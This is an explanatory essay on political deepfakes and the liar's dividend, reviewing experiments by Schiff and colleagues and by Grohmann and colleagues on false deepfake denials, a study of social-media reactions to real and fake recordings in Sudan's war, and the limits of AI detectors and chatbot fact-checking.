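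A political deepfake can include something the politician really said. A viewer of "King James" who searched for "Talarico God is nonbinary" would find reports that he really said it, and might conclude that the sermon was real. This is the opposite of a data void, because accurate pages would seem to confirm a fake. Searching for "Talarico AI ad" would work much better, but only someone who already suspected the video would think of it.

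Asking a chatbot about footage is risky during fast-moving events. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok while AI-generated scenes of strikes and recycled war footage spread on X. Indicator considers Grok right more often than wrong across many posts, but strongly advises against trusting a single answer about breaking news or conflict imagery. Chatbots can also reject real pictures. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reports that Grok and ChatGPT disputed photos posted by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, which PolitiFact found to be genuine.

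A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, can expose old footage with a new caption. It is much less useful against a newly generated video, which has no earlier copies to find. A genuine recording posted for the first time has none either, so finding no copies doesn't show whether a video is real.

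## Real footage dismissed as fake: politicians' denials and the war in Sudan

Politicians who falsely call a damaging recording fake hope to gain what legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the liar's dividend. In the Warren study, partisans doubted genuine clips that embarrassed their side even without a denial. A denial could give such people an excuse to doubt a recording, but it could also mislead people who have no preference and don't know what to believe.

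### Four real scandals

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with 15,287 American adults, run between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two from each party, had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In two experiments, 3,467 people watched a clip of the remark, about ten seconds long, while others read a transcript. The other three experiments used only text.

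Some participants then read a statement in which the politician falsely claimed that the story was fake. The researchers wrote two versions of this statement. One said that nobody can know what is true these days because there is so much misinformation, a strategy Schiff and colleagues call informational uncertainty. It doesn't depend on party loyalty, since someone who wants the right answer may give up on finding it. The researchers expected it to work best on people in the political middle.

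The other version, which the researchers call oppositional rallying, blamed the politician's opponents for the story. The researchers expected it to work mainly within the politician's own party, because it gives loyal supporters a reason to dismiss the scandal.

### Who became more supportive

Both claims increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text. Schiff and colleagues measured support by combining people's willingness to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. Across four experiments, the uncertainty claim raised this measure by 0.17 standard deviations and blaming opponents by 0.21, compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a denial.

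The table shows how people who read a transcript in one of the November 2022 experiments answered the question about supporting the politician. The percentages come from *Supporting Material for “The Liar’s Dividend”*.

| Respondents | Answer | No response | Uncertainty claim | Blamed opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician's own party | Would support | 23% | 40% | 36% |
| | Strongly against | 12% | 4% | 4% |
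| Independents | Would support | 11% | 13% | 14% |
| | Strongly against | 31% | 17% | 17% |
| Other party | Would support | 3% | 6% | 4% |
| | Strongly against | 72% | 55% | 59% |

The denials won new supporters almost entirely from the politician's own party. In the other party, they mostly turned strong opposition into milder opposition, which doesn't win votes in an election. Both changes raise average support, so Schiff and colleagues report gains across the political spectrum. Across the four experiments, blaming opponents raised the support measure by 0.28 standard deviations in the politician's own party and 0.17 in the other.

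### Who stopped believing the scandal

In the last experiment, which used only text, Schiff and colleagues asked whether the politician "really said" the offensive words. Without a denial, 44% of participants thought so. The share fell to 36% after the uncertainty claim and 35% after the claim that blamed opponents.

The denial lowered belief in the scandal at least as much in the other party as in the politician's own. If people were using it as an excuse to believe what they wanted, belief should have fallen mainly in the politician's own party. Estimates in the supporting material imply that blaming opponents lowered belief by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale in the other party and 0.1 points in the politician's own, although the difference could be due to chance. People in the other party had been more willing to believe the scandal, so their belief had more room to fall.

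Much of this may have been ordinary caution. The researchers left out most clues about which news organization had reported the remark. A short transcript from an unknown source is weak evidence, so readers had good reason to be less sure of it after the politician's denial. The denial might have had less effect if the report had come from a newspaper they trusted.

Support for a politician can also rise without a change in belief. Three earlier experiments asked a vaguer question, whether people believed "the story about the politician", and found no clear effect on belief. Some people may have liked the politician more for fighting back.

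It is also uncertain whether politicians gain more support by alleging misinformation than by simply denying a true story. The third experiment compared the uncertainty claim with a plain denial and an apology, all in response to text. The uncertainty claim produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance. Politicians used plain denials long before deepfakes, and may have gained nearly as much support from them.

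In the second experiment, a fact-check seemed to cancel the benefit of claiming uncertainty, but that benefit was only 0.08 standard deviations of support. People who read that a nonpartisan organization had confirmed the remark were no more supportive than those who had read no denial.

### Calling a video a deepfake

In a February 2021 experiment by Schiff and colleagues, neither blaming opponents nor claiming uncertainty clearly raised support for politicians whose remarks people had watched on video. When the researchers repeated the experiment in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, while the uncertainty claim again had no clear effect. They conclude that false claims are largely ineffective against video.

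That conclusion is too strong for the 2022 experiment. The supporting material includes results for a measure of support that leaves out the question about donating. On that measure, blaming opponents raised support by 0.15 standard deviations and the uncertainty claim raised it by 0.06, with margins of error of about 0.10, so the two claims might have worked equally well. Taken together, they raised support by 0.11 after video, which is unlikely to be chance and is about half the 0.23 increase after text.

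Another problem with comparing text and video is that the politicians' denials differed. Politicians responding to a video called it a deepfake, while those responding to a text story called it false and misleading. Calling a video a deepfake implies that somebody went to the trouble of fabricating it, which may have sounded far-fetched in 2021. Some of the gap could therefore come from a less believable denial rather than from people's trust in video.

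Denials may have worked better in 2022 because more people knew about deepfakes. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the two experiments. But the 2022 participants were also recruited through a different company and paid more attention, with 96% passing both attention checks, compared with 44% in 2021. The second experiment also took place just after the midterm elections, when party loyalty may have been stronger. Denials also became slightly more effective against text, so the change was probably not limited to video.

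### Two slurred speeches

Grohmann, Halle and Appel found a much larger effect in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. In early 2024, they showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of an American politician slurring their words during a speech. Some saw Dade Phelan, the Republican speaker of the Texas House, and others saw Robin Comey, a Democratic state representative in Connecticut. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with the claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologized.

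People who read the deepfake claim rated Phelan's leadership ability at 4.39 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.97 for those who read the apology. For Comey, the ratings were 4.07 and 3.01.

The deepfake claim also made people more suspicious of the footage. On a scale from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided, it raised the average from 4.09 to 5.21 for Phelan and from 3.32 to 4.12 for Comey. Comey's viewers therefore ended up undecided on average rather than convinced that the video was manipulated. The 4.09 average for Phelan shows that his viewers were undecided even after he apologized. Slowing a recording can make a sober person sound drunk, so people may have doubted this kind of clip from the start.

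| | Schiff and colleagues' video experiments | Grohmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 3,467 Americans | 182 people in Germany, mostly students |
| Date | February 2021 and November 2022 | Early 2024 |
| Genuine footage | Former politicians making offensive remarks | Serving politicians slurring their words |
| Alternative to the denial | Silence | An apology |
| Outcome | Support for the politician | Perceived leadership ability |
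| Effect of the denial | Between no clear effect and 0.14 standard deviations | About 1 standard deviation |

The apology most likely explains the difference. Slurred speech could come from illness or exhaustion, but a politician who apologizes for it seems to confirm the accusation of drunkenness. The low ratings may therefore reflect the harm done by apologizing rather than any benefit from lying. An apology for an offensive remark reveals less, because anyone can hear the remark on the recording. This would also explain why the American text experiment found such a small difference between an apology and a claim of misinformation.

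Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis also suggests this. Suspicion that someone had manipulated the video accounted for only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point difference in leadership ratings. Most of the rest could be damage from the apology. A group that received no response would have shown whether it was, and the researchers suggest adding one in future work.

They have other explanations for why earlier experiments found less of an effect. About half of the clips in Schiff's experiments were somewhat familiar to participants, and people who remember a scandal from the news won't easily accept that it never happened. Germans were unlikely to have heard of either state politician. Deepfakes had also improved and received far more publicity by 2024. Either explanation could be partly right, but the experiments differed in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

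Even if the apology inflated the leadership ratings, the German experiment shows that a false claim can make viewers doubt genuine footage more than an honest admission does. Motivated reasoning isn't needed to explain this, because the participants couldn't vote for Phelan or Comey and had little reason to care about either. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether a politician's own supporters are easier to convince.

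### Comments from Sudan's war

In April 2023, war broke out between Sudan's army, led by General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group led by General Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti. In *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, Mohamed (2025) studied how people on X reacted to one fake recording and one false claim of fakery. Mohamed collected the most-liked comments under each post and classified them by whether the commenter trusted the post and, if not, by the reasons given.

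The fake was an AI-generated audio recording from March 2024 in which Burhan seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. The news presenter Jonny Gould had posted it as genuine. Of 106 comments, 82% expressed distrust of the post and 9% expressed trust.

Mohamed reports that AI accounted for only 10.3% of the reasons commenters gave, while distrust of the person posting accounted for 37%. Other commenters defended the army or disputed Gould's description of Burhan as head of the Muslim Brotherhood. Mohamed concludes that people judged the recording mainly by their politics and its source.

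Some commenters also rejected the post without disputing the recording. Of the 87 distrustful comments, 24 disagreed with Gould's message but didn't challenge the audio, and some of these justified the orders they thought Burhan had given. This count assumes 146 labels across the 87 comments, which matches the published percentages, as a comment could have several labels. Including the 10 or so commenters who trusted the post, as many as a third of the commenters may have believed the fake was real. Mohamed counted silence about the audio as acceptance, so the true number could be lower.

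In July 2023, the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol posted a statement falsely claiming that a leaked recording of a conversation was AI-generated. In the recording, he and others expressed embarrassing political views. Of 105 comments, 91% rejected his denial and 2% accepted it.

The recording itself mattered much more here. The same calculation gives 128 labels on 96 distrustful comments, and in 45 of the 96 (47%), the commenter argued that AI could not have made the recording. One commenter pointed to a GPS device in the background and to two voices overlapping in a way that AI could not yet imitate. Others mentioned inside jokes and local slang. Many also attacked Ardol's reputation or told him to stand by his words, so politics clearly played a part. But Mohamed's general conclusion fits the reaction to the Burhan recording better than the reaction to this one.

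A denial can help the person who makes it even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) discusses trials at the International Criminal Court, where a commander could claim that someone cloned his voice in a genuine video of him giving an unlawful order. Even if the judges don't believe him, he may delay the case and force an expensive dispute between experts.

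### What the comments leave out

People who comment on a political post tend to care more about politics than those who only read it, and Mohamed chose the comments with the most likes. The results therefore describe the most popular reactions among commenters. They leave out readers who didn't comment and people who heard the recordings only on WhatsApp, where much of Sudan's disinformation circulates. People who aren't sure what to think are also unlikely to comment, so although only 3% of the comments on Ardol's post expressed uncertainty, many more readers may have been unsure.

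Comments also don't reliably show what people believe. A supporter of the army might privately suspect that the Burhan recording is genuine and still call Gould a liar in public, much as some survey respondents give answers that support their side but that they don't believe.

The evidence on political alignment is partly circular, because Mohamed had to infer people's loyalties from the same comments that showed their reactions. A commenter who wrote "We fully support our Sudanese military" may have rejected the recording out of loyalty, or for some other reason and mentioned the army as well. Telling these apart would require knowing people's politics beforehand. Mohamed acknowledges most of these limits and recommends controlled experiments.

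A third case from Sudan offers better evidence of what the wider public thought. Early in the war, supporters of the army spread a rumor that Hemedti was dead and that new footage of him was fake. Some said it was AI-generated, and others that it showed a twin or a robot. Mohamed cites a survey by Beam Reports, a Sudanese fact-checking organization, that included 378 people who had seen a video of Hemedti after hearing the rumor. Only 52.6% of them believed the video was real, and the rest rejected it or weren't sure.

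The rumor probably appealed to people who hated Hemedti or hoped his death would end the war. In the same survey, a third of the 557 respondents said news of his death had made them happy. If those people also doubted the video more than others did, that would be good evidence of motivated reasoning, but Mohamed doesn't report the comparison.

### Is the excuse getting better?

Nearly half of the distrustful commenters dismissed Ardol's excuse because they thought AI in 2023 could not produce such a complicated recording. As generators improve, fewer people will be able to say that with confidence, and a politician in the same position will be harder to refute. This should make the excuse more usable, both for partisans who want to reject a recording and for people who don't care either way.

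*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses this as a calculation. Suppose people think that a share *π* of political recordings are synthetic. A detector catches a share *s* of the synthetic ones and wrongly flags a share *f* of the genuine ones. If a recording passes the detector, the probability that it is fake is

*π*(1 − *s*) / (*π*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

The book treats this probability as the size of the liar's dividend. As an invented example, suppose *s* is 80% and *f* is 10%. If people think 5% of recordings are synthetic, they will give a politician who denies a genuine one about a 1% chance of being right. If they think half are synthetic, the chance is 18%. If the fakes also improve until the detector catches only 40% of them, the chance rises to 40%.

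AI detection tools can also give people an excuse to dismiss real images. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) of NewsGuard tested five tools on 15 authentic photos related to the war between the United States and Iran. The tools misclassified the photos as AI-generated 13% of the time, and the worst tool did so for 40% of them. Someone who wants to deny a real photo can try several tools and publish only the result that supports the denial.

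The calculation depends on what people believe about AI, which may have little to do with how good or common the fakes are. The rumor about Hemedti spread when Sudan had few AI fakes. But a crude denial may fail even when AI could have produced the recording, if enough people recognize the voices or the event.

There is little evidence that false denials work better than they used to. Nate Persily, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Walker that he worries more about people dismissing real material than about AI fooling them. Poynter, a journalism institute, wrote in March 2026 that politicians and even police had learned to dismiss genuine photos and videos. These are informed opinions about a growing problem, but neither measures how often people dismiss real footage as fake or how often others believe them.

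Only Schiff's two video experiments, which used the same design 21 months apart, allow a close comparison over time. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes* (2024) suggests that false claims about video may become more effective as people learn more about deepfakes. The increase between 2021 and 2022 fits that prediction, but the change of recruitment company or the recent election could also explain it. Repeating the experiment with current participants would be a better test, particularly if some of them first saw how convincing new fakes can be. Adding a plain denial, such as "I never said that", would show how much of the benefit comes from blaming deepfakes and how much any politician could get from denial alone.
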